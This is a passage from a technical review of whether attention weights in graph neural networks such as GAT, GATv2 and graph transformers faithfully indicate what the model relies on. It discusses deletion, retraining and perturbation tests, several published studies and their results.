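But retraining produces a different model, so ROAR's results reflect the key features of a dataset more than one particular model, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), the accuracy attainable after retraining depends on how much the modified data reduces uncertainty about the labels (the mutual information between the two).

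A retraining test can therefore be wrong about reliance whether or not the attention weights are accurate. Suppose a DBLP model bases its predictions entirely on conferences but gives terms a weight of 0.9. A new model trained only on terms might still classify 90% of authors correctly, so the weights would seem to pass the test. Now suppose the model relies on conferences and gives them the 0.9 weight instead. A new model trained without conferences could learn to use terms and lose little accuracy, so the correct ranking would seem to fail.

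*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) suggests that this kind of substitution may explain one of its results, in which combinations of other variables could replace most of the variables removed. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) addresses redundancy by removing words in stages and retraining the model after each stage. For relations, this would mean retraining and recomputing the attention after each removal, so that a substitute could rise in the ranking once the original is gone. The later rankings would then describe the retrained models rather than the original model.

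Redundancy also means that the highest-ranked relations may not form the best set. Li, Guo and colleagues learn a strength for each meta-path, draw 200 sets at random, favouring strong paths, and keep the set with the lowest validation loss. Without this last step, macro-F1 on IMDB fell from 66.99 to 65.46. When they instead trained on 30 randomly chosen paths, macro-F1 averaged over 20 such choices fell from 66.99 to 52.13 on IMDB, but only from 95.35 to 93.57 on DBLP, so even a poor ranking could still lead to a high score on DBLP.

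They argue that the dataset mainly determines which paths are effective. As evidence, they gave their selected paths to HAN, whose micro-F1 rose by 1.3 to 2.4 points on four datasets. *LAMP* (2024) tried 26 combinations of five ACM meta-paths and found that no combination was best for every model. One of the five paths overlapped with more than half of each of the other four. A path's usefulness thus depends partly on the model and on which other relations the model receives.

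### Deleting the same relations from the original model

To test whether BR-GCN relied on its top-ranked relations, we would delete them from its input, keep its trained parameters fixed, and measure how much its outputs change. We would then repeat the test with the lowest-ranked relations and with several random sets, and compare the changes.

The comparison should match the number of edges as well as the number of relations. AM has about 45,000 edges per relation on average, but the paper doesn't give the number of edges in each selection. If the top relations are common, deleting them removes more of the graph than deleting 13 random relations. Matching the number of edges near the labelled artefacts would be better still, because a two-layer model can't use edges more than two steps away.

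Researchers running this test also have to specify whether the model recomputes its weights after the deletion. When Di Mauro and colleagues scored fixed edge rankings from GNNExplainer both ways, the two scores differed in seven of 11 combinations of dataset and model. In their nine control cases, where the models add up messages without normalising them, the two scores were within 0.00001 of each other.

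Retraining would still be useful alongside this test. Suppose that deleting the top tenth of relations from the trained BR-GCN lowered its accuracy by 30 points, while random deletions matched for number of edges lowered it by five. If a new model trained without the top tenth lost only one point, the original BR-GCN would have relied heavily on relations that the task doesn't require.

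## Whether attention on neighbours predicts the effect of deleting them

Several researchers have tested whether a trained model's output changes most when they intervene on the neighbours with the largest attention weights. BR-GCN's relation weights still need this kind of test. The models in these studies have no separate channels for relations, so the results concern individual neighbours. Attention does well in some of the tests and badly in others, partly because the researchers turn weights into scores in different ways.

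### Averaging over layers and the computation tree

A graph attention network (GAT) with several layers computes a weight for every edge in every layer. Earlier studies that used these weights as explanations mostly averaged them over the layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that this average misrepresents the model, and they propose a score called GAtt.

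Suppose films T and U share an actor, and so do U and V, but T and V don't. A two-layer network classifies T, and each film also counts as its own neighbour.

| Layer | Receiving film | Weight on T | Weight on U | Weight on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | T | 0.70 | 0.30 | – |
| First | U | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Last | T | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |

Suppose U also gives V a weight of 0.90 in the last layer. U's last-layer weights can't affect T, because no further layer carries the result from U to T. The first-layer weight of 0.90 can, but it is multiplied by the 0.20 that T gives U in the last layer, which gives 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. Averaging across layers still gives 0.90 for the edge from V to U and 0.25 for the edge from U to T, so the more distant edge looks more than three times as important.

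The edge from U to T affects the prediction through both layers. In the last layer, it carries information with a weight of 0.20. In the first layer, it carries information with a weight of 0.30, which T then keeps with a weight of 0.80, adding 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. The edge's total is 0.44, so the ranking reverses.

Shin and colleagues draw this calculation as a computation tree. The target node is the root, the nodes it draws on in the last layer are one level down, and the nodes that those draw on in the layer before are below them. An edge close to the target usually appears several times in the tree, while a distant edge may appear only once, near the bottom. If αₘ(i→j) is the weight that node j gives to node i in layer m, the score of that edge for target v is

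GAtt(i→j) = Σₘ αₘ(i→j) × Pₘ(j→v)

Pₘ(j→v) is the product of the weights along a route from j to v through the layers after m, summed over all such routes. In the last layer, it is 1 if j is the target and 0 otherwise. ie-HGCN uses the same kind of product to score meta-paths, but GAtt adds the products up for one edge. In a network with a single layer of neighbour attention, GAtt equals the neighbour weight, so it makes no correction in a one-layer HAN.

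GAtt also ignores the values passed along the edges. Suppose the network is linear and the features of T, U and V are the single numbers 1, −3 and 5. With all the weights held fixed, deleting the edge from V to U changes T's output by 0.18 × 5 = 0.90. Deleting the edge from U to T, which has the higher GAtt score, changes the output by only 0.16, because the 0.88 it removes in the last layer and the −0.72 it removes in the first nearly cancel.

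### Faithfulness in GAT and GATv2

Shin and colleagues compared GAtt with the layer average and with random scores on four citation networks (Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Arxiv) and three networks of university web pages (Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin). They used GAT and GATv2, a later version in which the ranking of a node's neighbours can depend on which node receives the information. For 100 target nodes in each dataset, they reduced the attention on one edge at a time and recorded the drop in the probability of the predicted class. The table gives the Pearson correlation between score and drop for two-layer networks, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

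| Dataset | GAT, GAtt | GAT, average | GATv2, GAtt | GATv2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

For GAT, the correlations are high and GAtt improves greatly on averaging. For GATv2, GAtt is usually better than the average, but it predicts the size of the drop poorly. Results for three-layer networks were similar. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that GAT ranks any two neighbours in the same order for every receiving node, which makes its weights behave more predictably. If they are right, attention is a better guide to GAT partly because of a limitation that GATv2 was designed to remove.

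Even for GAT, a high Pearson correlation doesn't guarantee a good ranking. A few edges near the target can have both large scores and large effects, and these dominate the correlation. On Arxiv, Kendall's tau for the two-layer GAT was only 0.20, although the Pearson correlation was 0.78. This means that GAtt ranked about 60% of pairs of edges in the same order as the measured drop, compared with half for random scores. On Citeseer, tau was 0.76.

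The results look better for predicting whether the label changes at all. The measure is the AUC, the probability that an edge whose reduction changed the label had a higher score than one whose reduction didn't. GAtt reached 0.87 to 0.99 for two-layer GATs and 0.73 to nearly 1 for two-layer GATv2s. Shin and colleagues consider this the most important measure in practice. But random scores, which should have an AUC of about 0.5, had one of 0.13 for the two-layer GATv2 on Pubmed. This suggests that very few edges changed a label there, so GAtt's 0.997 may be based on only a few cases.

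On Cora, two-layer networks using two versions of a third model, SuperGAT, had Pearson correlations of 0.13 and 0.17 and rank correlations slightly below zero. Using several attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights, had less effect on the correlations in shallow networks. With eight heads, two-layer GATs still had correlations above 0.8 on the three smaller citation networks. In three-layer GATs, the correlations fell from about 0.86 with one head to between 0.60 and 0.70 with eight.

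### Setting a score to zero

Shin and colleagues set an edge's raw attention score to zero and reran the softmax instead of deleting the edge, because they wanted to avoid giving the network unfamiliar inputs. The edge stays in the graph and keeps some weight, since the exponential of zero is 1.

When an edge's raw score is set to zero, its new weight depends on the level of the other scores, which can't be determined from the original weights. If three neighbours all have raw scores of 3, each has a weight of one third, and setting one score to zero cuts that neighbour's weight to 0.02. If all three scores are 0, the weights are also one third each, but setting one score to zero changes nothing. An edge with a negative score gains weight when its score is set to zero.

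The size of the intervention therefore varies from edge to edge. When most scores are positive, the neighbour with the largest weight also has its score changed the most, which would make attention look more faithful than it is. Ordinary deletion would avoid this but give the network less familiar inputs. Di Mauro and colleagues found that rankings can perform differently under two kinds of edge removal, which is a reason to try both.

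### Planted explanations

Shin and colleagues also tested GAtt on two artificial graphs for which the correct explanations are known in advance. BA-Shapes contains 80 small house-shaped patterns attached to a random graph. The network must identify a node's position in a house, and the correct explanation is the edges of that house. In Infection, the label is the distance to the nearest infected node, and the correct explanation is the path from that node. The table gives the AUC for separating correct edges from the rest in three-layer networks. The last column gives the best AUC among seven post-hoc explainers, including GNNExplainer.

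| Model and dataset | GAtt | Average over layers | GNNExplainer | Best post-hoc explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, BA-Shapes | 0.959 | 0.798 | 0.892 | 0.992 |
| GAT, Infection | 0.998 | 0.879 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| GATv2, BA-Shapes | 0.962 | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.992 |
| GATv2, Infection | 0.863 | 0.472 | 0.761 | 0.818 |

GAtt was better than all seven explainers on Infection, and it needs no training of its own. However, this test measures whether attention agrees with the edges the task intended, and a network can get the right label without using those edges. The Infection results are still informative because there are few other ways to get the label right. GATv2 classified 99.9% of the test nodes correctly, compared with 92.7% for GAT, so it presumably used the infection path at least as much. Its attention nevertheless identified the path less well than GAT's, so the weakness seems to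 lie in the attention weights rather than in what the network had learned.

### What GAtt's two corrections add

GAtt differs from the layer average in two ways, and Shin and colleagues removed each in turn. One variant adds up an edge's weights wherever the edge appears in the tree but doesn't multiply them by the later weights. The other does multiply by the later weights, but averages over the edge's appearances instead of summing over them. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's scores and the drop in probability for GATs.

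| Dataset and layers | GAtt | Without multiplying | Averaging appearances | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Cora, 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Citeseer, 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Citeseer, 3 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Pubmed, 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Pubmed, 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

Both corrections help in every case, and multiplication matters more with three layers, where routes to the target are longer.

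The two-layer results also suggest that much of GAtt's success comes from where an edge sits relative to the target. In a two-layer network, the variant without multiplication differs from the layer average mainly by counting edges into the target twice and more distant edges once, and that alone seems to account for most of the improvement. Edges next to the target are likely to matter more, whatever their attention weights.

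In the example with three films, equal weights would give a GAtt score of 0.75 to the edge from U to T and 0.17 to the edge from V to U, so the nearer edge would still rank first. Both variants in the ablation keep the learned weights. Testing a version of GAtt with equal weights would show how much the learned weights add beyond the edge's position, which is the more important comparison for anyone interested in attention.

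Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable" once the weights are processed properly. The claim is reasonable for GAT, subject to the reservations about position and zeroed scores. Averaging over layers is clearly a bad way to read the weights, and some earlier negative results for attention may partly reflect it. GAtt is also up to 58 times faster than PGExplainer, a post-hoc explainer that trains a separate network to score edges. The claim is too strong for attention-based networks in general. With GATv2 and SuperGAT, GAtt was good at picking out the edges whose deletion changed a label but poor at predicting how far the probability would fall. Shin and colleagues leave a systematic study of different attention designs to future work.

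### Removing regions from a picture

Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans (2026) report a more direct deletion test in *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs*. They divide each picture into seven regions and model how the regions relate using a graph attention network with the regions as nodes. The network sorts photographs into 24 types of composition, such as "perspective" or "pattern".

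They rank each region by its total outgoing attention, which they describe as its influence on the other regions. The supplement defines this as the sum of the weights the region assigns, but under the usual softmax that sum would be 1 for every region. The ranking makes sense only if they sum the weights a region receives.

Behrad and colleagues then set the regions' vectors to zero one after another, from highest attention to lowest, from lowest to highest, or in random order. At each step they measured the average drop in the probability of the categories the model had originally predicted. Removing only the highest-attention region lowered this probability by 0.180 on average, compared with 0.037 for a random region. Removing the lowest-attention regions first had little effect until most of the regions were gone.

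The curves plot the drop in probability against the share of regions removed. The area between the highest-first and random curves was 0.1449, and the area between the random and lowest-first curves was 0.1040. Since the share runs from 0 to 1, each area equals the average gap between the two curves. Removing the highest-attention regions first therefore lowered the probability by about 0.14 more, on average, than removing regions at random. All three curves end at a drop of about 0.40, when every region is blank.

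In a retention test, high-attention regions also contributed more to the model's performance. Its F1 score fell only from 80.4 with all seven regions to 73.8 with the three highest-attention regions, but it fell to 36.9 with the three lowest.

This is good evidence that attention picks out regions that this model relies on, but it doesn't show that attention is the reason. The classifier receives the regions' own vectors as well as the attention network's output, so blanking a region also removes a copy that didn't pass through the attention network. The random comparison also doesn't match regions by size, and a large central figure might attract attention and matter to the prediction for separate reasons. The test covers only the model trained on photographs, because the model for scoring paintings gave its regions nearly equal weights.

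### Large ratios and small effects in a hypergraph

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models*, built HGNAN, a model for hypergraphs, which are graphs whose edges can join more than two nodes. HGNAN computes a separate contribution from each feature of each neighbour, multiplies it by that neighbour's weight, and adds up the results. The weights are computed much as in GAT. Because the model is additive, there are fewer ways for a neighbour's weight to differ from the effect of deleting that neighbour than in an ordinary network.

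Researchers removed the neighbours with the largest attention weights, rescaled the remaining weights, and measured how much the predicted class's probability dropped. They compared this with the drop after removing random neighbours. NTU2012 contains 3D objects in 67 classes, and Pokec is a social network with two classes of user.

| Neighbours removed | NTU2012, by weight | NTU2012, random | Ratio | Pokec, by weight | Pokec, random | Ratio |
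|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0048 | 0.0004 | 12.2 | 0.0014 | 0.0008 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0017 | 9.7 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.0387 | 0.0128 | 3.0 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.0419 | 0.0248 | 1.7 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 1.0 |

The ratio of 12.2 is large, but it comes from a drop of less than half a percentage point. Removing even the top 20 neighbours lowered the probability by only about four points, while removing the most important fifth of the features lowered it by 50 points. The weights can therefore identify the neighbours that matter most even when the model relies very little on any of them.

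Zero weights probably also account for part of the ratio. HGNAN's weights are sparse. Feng and colleagues examine one NTU2012 object for which only 7 of 52 neighbouring nodes had a weight above zero. If random removal draws on all 52, it usually picks a node that the model ignores. If the seven mattered equally, removing any one of them would have 52/7, or about 7.4, times the average effect of a random removal, even though the differences among their weights would not reflect any difference in importance. Drawing the random neighbours only from those with non-zero weights would be a stricter test.

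On Pokec, 79% of the nodes have no neighbours, and a network that ignores the hypergraph did slightly better than HGNAN. HGNAN relies so little on neighbours here that deleting them has hardly any effect for the attention weights to predict.

Feng and colleagues' other model predicts missing chemical reactions in a cell's metabolism. It ranks other reactions by their complete contribution, which is a distance factor multiplied by the response to the reaction's features. On two of the four datasets, removing the top ten reactions for each prediction lowered the AUC by 4.7 and 5.0 points, while removing ten at random lowered it by at most 0.02. On the other two, removing the top ten made a difference of only about half a point. The ranking uses no attention weights, but the results support the earlier case for measuring weight and content together.

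### What a win over random deletion establishes

Beating random deletion is a weak test. Suppose deleting each of five neighbours lowers a probability by the amounts below, and attention ranks them as shown.

| Neighbour | Drop when deleted | Rank by attention |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 5 |
| B | 0.12 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 |
| D | 0.02 | 3 |
| E | 0.01 | 4 |

Deleting a random neighbour lowers the probability by 0.10 on average. Deleting B, which has the highest attention weight, lowers it by 0.12, so attention does better than random deletion even though it ranks the most important neighbour, A, last. Also testing the deletion of the lowest-ranked neighbour would reveal the mistake, because deleting A has three times the effect of a random deletion. Behrad and colleagues include this check, but Feng and colleagues' neighbour test doesn't.

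The number of neighbours also limits how far the effect of deleting the most-attended one can exceed the average. If no deletion raises the probability, the largest effect can be at most five times the average with five neighbours, and at most 52 times with 52. The picture study's result is therefore stronger than it looks. An average drop of 0.037 over seven regions means that the seven separate drops add up to about 0.26. The region with the most attention accounts for 0.18 of this, or roughly 70%, and the other six drops average about 0.013.

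These are averages over 9,600 pictures, so attention could predict the effect of deletion well in most pictures and very badly in some. A fuller test would delete each region separately in every picture and report how often the region with the most attention was also the one whose deletion had the largest effect. With only seven regions, this would be feasible.

### Deleting attention heads in graph transformers

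The tests so far use attention to rank the neighbours that a model combines. *DARTS-GT* examines whether the pattern of attention shows how important a whole set of attention weights is. Graph transformers are networks in which a node can attend to every other node, or in sparse versions only to its neighbours. Each layer has several heads, and each head computes its own attention weights and output. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by a matrix. Heads work in parallel, like channels, but they have no channel weights.

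Chakraborty and Minary (2025), in *DARTS-GT*, silence one head at a time by setting its output to zero, with all the parameters fixed. Their main measure, head deviation, is the loss without the head minus the loss with it. They derive two others from it:

- Specialization is the standard deviation of the head deviations for one graph. It is high when a few heads matter much more than the rest.
- Focus takes the five heads with the largest deviations, finds the 10% of nodes that receive the most attention in each, and averages the overlap between every pair of heads.

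Head deviation measures whether a head helps the model get the right answer, which is slightly different from whether the model relies on that head. If removing a head moves a numerical prediction from 0.1 above the true value to 0.1 below it, the output has changed but the absolute error hasn't. Focus is also based on the assumption that attention identifies the important nodes. Chakraborty and Minary delete heads but not nodes, so their claim to find the nodes that drive predictions still depends on the attention weights.

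One 209-node graph from a peptide dataset illustrates the mismatch between a head's attention pattern and its effect. In GPS, a graph transformer that runs a message-passing network alongside its attention, the most important head concentrated on a few nodes and had a deviation of 0.317. A head with evenly spread attention looked more prominent in the plot but had a deviation of 0.113. In a standard graph transformer, by contrast, the most important head spread its attention widely (0.262), and a sharply concentrated one mattered less (0.188).

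To test this more systematically, Chakraborty and Minary took each head of their own model and measured the entropy of the attention that nodes receive, which is high when attention is spread out. For every peptide in the test set, they calculated the rank correlation between the heads' entropies and their deviations. The median correlation was 0.167, with a standard deviation of 0.437, and values for individual peptides ranged from −1 to 1. They conclude that inspecting attention patterns can't replace deletion.

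The conclusion is sound, but the wide range of correlations is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The model has only eight heads, in two layers of four. Correlations between unrelated rankings of eight items have a standard deviation of 0.38, so most of the spread could be due to chance. The positive median means heads with diffuse attention mattered slightly more, contrary to the paper's interpretation that positive correlations favour concentrated heads.

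For one molecule in another dataset, silencing any single attention head of GPS changed the loss by less than five billionths. One could plot and interpret the heads' attention patterns, but the prediction hardly depended on any one head. Other heads may have compensated for the silenced one, or the message-passing network may have carried the information.

### From neighbours to channels

Neighbour weights sum to one in every channel, even one the model hardly uses, so their success in predicting the effect of deleting neighbours is not evidence that channel weights are faithful.

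Suppose a film has two neighbours through actors and two through directors. The table gives each neighbour's score for comedy and its weight within the channel. The channel weights are 0.7 for actors and 0.3 for directors, and the final score is the weighted sum.

| Channel | Neighbour scores | Neighbour weights | Channel score | Channel's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 |
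| Directors | 5 and 5 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 5 | 1.5 |

If we delete neighbours and keep the old attention weights, attention perfectly ranks the effects of deletion within each channel. It still ranks the channels wrongly, because directors contribute about twice as much as actors despite having less than half the weight. Neighbours in the same channel pass through the same calculation and are often similar films, so their vectors may well have similar sizes. Vector sizes can differ much more between channels, especially in models with separate parameters for each relation.

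Deleting a channel is also a bigger change than deleting a neighbour. If the model recomputes its weights, removing one of 50 neighbours usually leaves the other weights almost unchanged, whereas removing one of two channels gives the other all the weight. Deleting a channel also removes all its neighbours at once. Because neighbours can substitute for one another, even the exact effects of deleting them one at a time may not sum to the effect of deleting the relation.

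## When graph attention is nearly uniform or changes under small perturbations

Ranking neighbours by attention makes sense only if the weights differ for a reason. If they are almost equal, or if a few extra edges can reorder them, a film's most heavily weighted neighbour may rank first by chance. Researchers have studied this problem using theorems about random graphs and attacks on real graphs, mostly for neighbour weights.

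### A random graph with two groups

In *Graph Attention Retrospective*, Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) analyse attention on random graphs generated by the contextual stochastic block model. The model puts each node in one of two groups with equal probability. The node's features follow a normal distribution centred on μ for one group and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ. An edge joins two nodes with probability p if they belong to the same group and q if they don't.

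Suppose there are 500 action films and 500 dramas. Each film has one feature, +1 for action or −1 for drama, plus noise. If two films are linked with probability p = 0.05 when they share a genre and q = 0.01 when they don't, a typical film has 25 neighbours from its own genre and five from the other. Good attention weights would be larger for the 25 neighbours of the same genre.

*Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple attention rule for such graphs. A neighbour gets a score of t if its feature has the same sign as the receiving film's, and −t otherwise. The table gives approximate results for t = 2, assuming every film has exactly 25 and five neighbours and doesn't count as its own neighbour.

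| | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films classified correctly from their own feature | nearly 100% | 98% | 69% |
| Correct with equal weights on all 30 neighbours | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 97% |
| Correct with same-sign attention | nearly 100% | 98% | 69% |
| Share of attention on the five films of the other genre | 0.4% | 3% | 15% |

With σ = 0.2, attention clearly picks out the right neighbours, but the films' own features are already enough to classify them. With σ = 2, the graph raises accuracy from 69% to 97%, but attention puts 15% of its weight on the wrong genre, hardly less than the 17% that equal weights would give. Same-sign attention loses the benefit of the graph because a drama whose noisy feature looks like action attends to other films that look like action, and so is still misclassified.

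### The theorems

Fountoulakis and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in general. In their "easy" case, μ/σ grows faster than √(log n) as the number of nodes n grows. A suitable attention mechanism then gives each neighbour in the same group a weight close to 2/(np), which is 0.04 in the film example, and gives the others far less. If q is larger than p, neighbours in the other group get the larger weights instead. A network with these weights classifies every node correctly with high probability, even when p and q are almost equal, but so does a linear classifier that ignores the graph.

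In the "hard" case, the groups overlap. They show that if μ/σ is below √(2 log n), or about 3.7 for 1,000 nodes, and there are enough edges between groups, no attention mechanism can reliably separate all the edges within groups from those between groups. Their proof uses the best possible classifier of an edge given its two nodes' features, which misjudges at least a share 2(1 − Φ(μ/σ))² of the edges between groups, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 2 this share is 19%, while the same-sign rule in the example misjudges 43%.

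A further result for the original GAT applies when μ is at most a constant multiple of σ and the parameters are bounded. For almost every node, at least nine tenths of the neighbours in each group have weights of the order of 1/(number of neighbours). These weights can still differ by a constant factor. One film could have a weight of 0.06 and another 0.02, but the difference would come mostly from noise in their features, so it would be weak evidence about their genres.

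These theorems concern whether the weights identify useful neighbours, not whether a trained model relies on them.

In simulations, the original GAT failed to separate the two kinds of edges even in the easy case, where the groups were far apart. GAT ranks neighbours in the same order for every node, so a single set of weights that favours action films for action films also favours them for dramas. The mechanism in the theorem avoids this by computing each score with a small two-layer network.

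### When informative weights and a useful graph coincide

The theorems suggest a good rule of thumb, that neighbour weights are easiest to interpret where the graph matters least. But the boundary in the theorems concerns perfect classification, and there is a wide range of cases between the extremes. With σ = 0.5, the film example is on the hard side of the boundary, yet attention puts only 3% of its weight on the wrong genre, and using the graph can still correct about 23 films that would be misclassified from their own features alone.

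Better weights also improve accuracy only to a limited extent. Fountoulakis and colleagues prove that even when attention uses exact information about which edges connect nodes in the same group, it can't classify every node correctly if the node features are noisy enough. In the film example with σ = 2, averaging only the 25 neighbours from the same genre would raise accuracy from 97% to 99.4%. Most of the improvement over 69% comes from averaging many neighbours, whatever their weights.

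Ma and colleagues make the trade-off more precise by comparing two sources of noise. Structure noise is (p + q)/(p − q), which is high when edges reveal little about the groups, and feature noise is σ/μ. They prove that attention helps when structure noise is high and feature noise is low. In the reverse case, equal weights do better, and stronger attention does more harm. They also added noise to the features of the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. GAT beat a graph convolutional network when they added little noise but fell behind as they added more.

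The results for deeper networks are an important exception to the rule of thumb. A network whose early layers average neighbours equally, which reduces the noise, and whose later layers use strong attention can classify every node correctly with much noisier features than a single attention layer can handle. The later weights would clearly separate the groups, and the prediction would still need the graph. But the early layers, whose weights are equal, would have extracted much of the information.

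### Real graphs with adjusted features

Fountoulakis and colleagues also checked their results on Cora, PubMed, CiteSeer and ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network. In each, they divided the nodes into two groups, one class and all the rest. To control the distance between the groups, they used the true labels to compute each group's average features, subtracted that average from the group's features, and then added μ to one group and −μ to the other.

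As the distance grew, the average weight on edges within a group became much larger than on edges between groups. As it shrank, both averages approached what equal weights would give. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the edges being random in the way the model assumes. But the experiment doesn't show which case the original features belong to. Fountoulakis and colleagues also set the attention parameters by formula instead of training them, so it is unclear how often training would find parameters this good.

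Individual weights varied a lot around these averages, with standard deviations sometimes more than half the average. Much of this variation arises because nodes divide their attention among different numbers of neighbours. Comparing weights across nodes can therefore be misleading even when attention works well.

### Attacks that add nodes and edges

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, study a different problem, that small changes to a graph alter both the predictions and the ranking of neighbours. Their attack adds 20 nodes and 20 random edges, then adjusts the new nodes' features to cause as much disruption as possible. They propose a replacement for ordinary attention, called FGAI, and compare it with adversarial training, a standard defence that trains a model on disrupted inputs. The table gives micro-F1 before and after the attack.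 The scores are averages over five runs, except possibly on the largest dataset, for which they report no spread.

| Dataset | Ordinary GAT | GAT with adversarial training | GAT with FGAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Photo | 0.821 → 0.236 | 0.845 → 0.823 | 0.867 → 0.864 |
| Amazon-CS | 0.773 → 0.366 | 0.758 → 0.756 | 0.825 → 0.825 |
| Coauthor-CS | 0.901 → 0.634 | 0.907 → 0.840 | 0.899 → 0.891 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.948 → 0.731 | 0.949 → 0.789 | 0.949 → 0.949 |
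| ogbn-arXiv | 0.681 → 0.072 | 0.683 → 0.674 | 0.676 → 0.676 |

The accuracy losses for ordinary GAT are surprisingly large given the attack described. On Amazon-Photo, predictions for more than half of the 6,120 test nodes went from right to wrong. But the paper describes a one-layer network, in which 20 new edges could directly affect at most 20 existing nodes. Even with a second layer, they would typically reach only about 600. The attack probably involved more than the description implies, for example 20 edges for each new node.

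The attention weights also became more stable with FGAI. Hu and colleagues compared the weights before and after the attack using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. On Amazon-Photo, FGAI reduced the divergence to about a fifth of its value for ordinary GAT. Layer normalisation, which rescales each node's representation, reduced it almost as much, but the F1 of the layer-normalised model was only 0.443 before the attack.

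Theory doesn't yet provide a useful limit on how much GAT's outputs can change when a graph's edges change. Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, but it is never tighter than a simple bound on the distance between any two outputs, whatever the graphs. The upper bound assumes the largest possible change at every node whose neighbours change, however little attention the added or removed neighbours get.

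They suggest using the attention weights to sharpen the bound. In a single layer, suppose a neighbour has weight α and vector x, and the weighted average of all the neighbours is h. If we delete that neighbour and rerun the softmax, the average moves by

α(h − x) / (1 − α)

A very small weight therefore guarantees a small change in the average unless x is far from h, but a large weight doesn't guarantee a large one, because the average stays the same if x equals h. So low attention is better evidence that a neighbour doesn't matter than high attention is that it does.

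### Four requirements for stable attention

Hu and colleagues define a faithful interpretation by four requirements on the replacement attention:

- Its k most heavily weighted neighbours largely overlap with those of the original attention.
- These top neighbours stay largely the same when noise changes the attention weights slightly.
- The model's predictions stay close to those it makes with the original attention.
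- The predictions also change little when noise changes the attention weights slightly.

For example, if the original attention ranks films A, B and C highest and the replacement ranks A, B and D highest, the overlap is two thirds.

Training alternates between two steps. The first searches for the noise, up to a fixed size, that most disrupts the ranking or the predictions. The second adjusts the attention to reduce this disruption while keeping its top weights and predictions close to the original. The overlap changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't optimize it directly. Hu and colleagues replace it with the average difference between the two versions' weights, taken over the positions that either version ranks in its top k.

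They apply the noise to the attention weights, not to the graph, reasoning that any disturbance eventually changes the weights. This makes training simpler, but a new neighbour also adds a new vector to the sum. Attention that tolerates noise in its weights could still be vulnerable to an unusual vector.

Also, k is about half the number of edges in the whole graph. Nodes with few neighbours give each one a larger weight, so many of the top k edges would be the same even if every node weighted its neighbours equally. A large overlap is therefore weak evidence that the replacement preserves the original ranking of each node's neighbours.

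### Deleting edges before and after the attack

Hu and colleagues also ran a deletion test. They ranked the edges by attention, removed up to half of them and measured the share of originally correct predictions that stayed correct. On the clean Amazon-Photo graph, each 10% of edges removed from the top of ordinary GAT's ranking lowered this share by about 13 percentage points, compared with four points from the bottom. For FGAI, the drops were 12 and three points.

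After the attack, removing ordinary GAT's low-attention edges improved its predictions by about 11 points per 10% of edges. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a complete loss of interpretability. It does suggest that some low-attention edges were making the predictions much worse. FGAI's results barely changed after the attack, with a loss of 12 points from removing high-attention edges and two from removing low-attention edges.

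This evidence is useful because it tests the weights against the model's behaviour, but it has the same problem as the choice of k. Removing the highest weights across the whole graph tends to isolate nodes with few neighbours first, which could hurt accuracy even if the attention weights within each node's neighbourhood were uninformative. Repeating the test with equal weights, or removing the same share of each node's edges, would separate the effect of neighbour count from that of attention.

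### Stability without faithfulness

An explanation can be stable without being faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation's sensitivity as its largest change when the input changes slightly, so an explanation that never changes has the lowest possible sensitivity. For example, if deleting one neighbour lowers a predicted probability by 0.30 and deleting another lowers it by 0.02, an explanation that always assigns 0.16 to each is stable but understates the first effect and overstates the second.

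Hu and colleagues require the replacement to resemble the original attention, which rules out an arbitrary constant. But the resemblance only helps if the original attention was faithful. If the original was already stable, it meets all four requirements unchanged, whether or not its weights match the effects of deleting neighbours.

Hu and colleagues' last requirement, that predictions withstand as much noise in the attention weights as possible, can work against faithfulness. In the extreme case, the output wouldn't depend on the weights at all, as in the earlier example with redundant channels. The model would be very robust, but its weights would explain nothing about its prediction.

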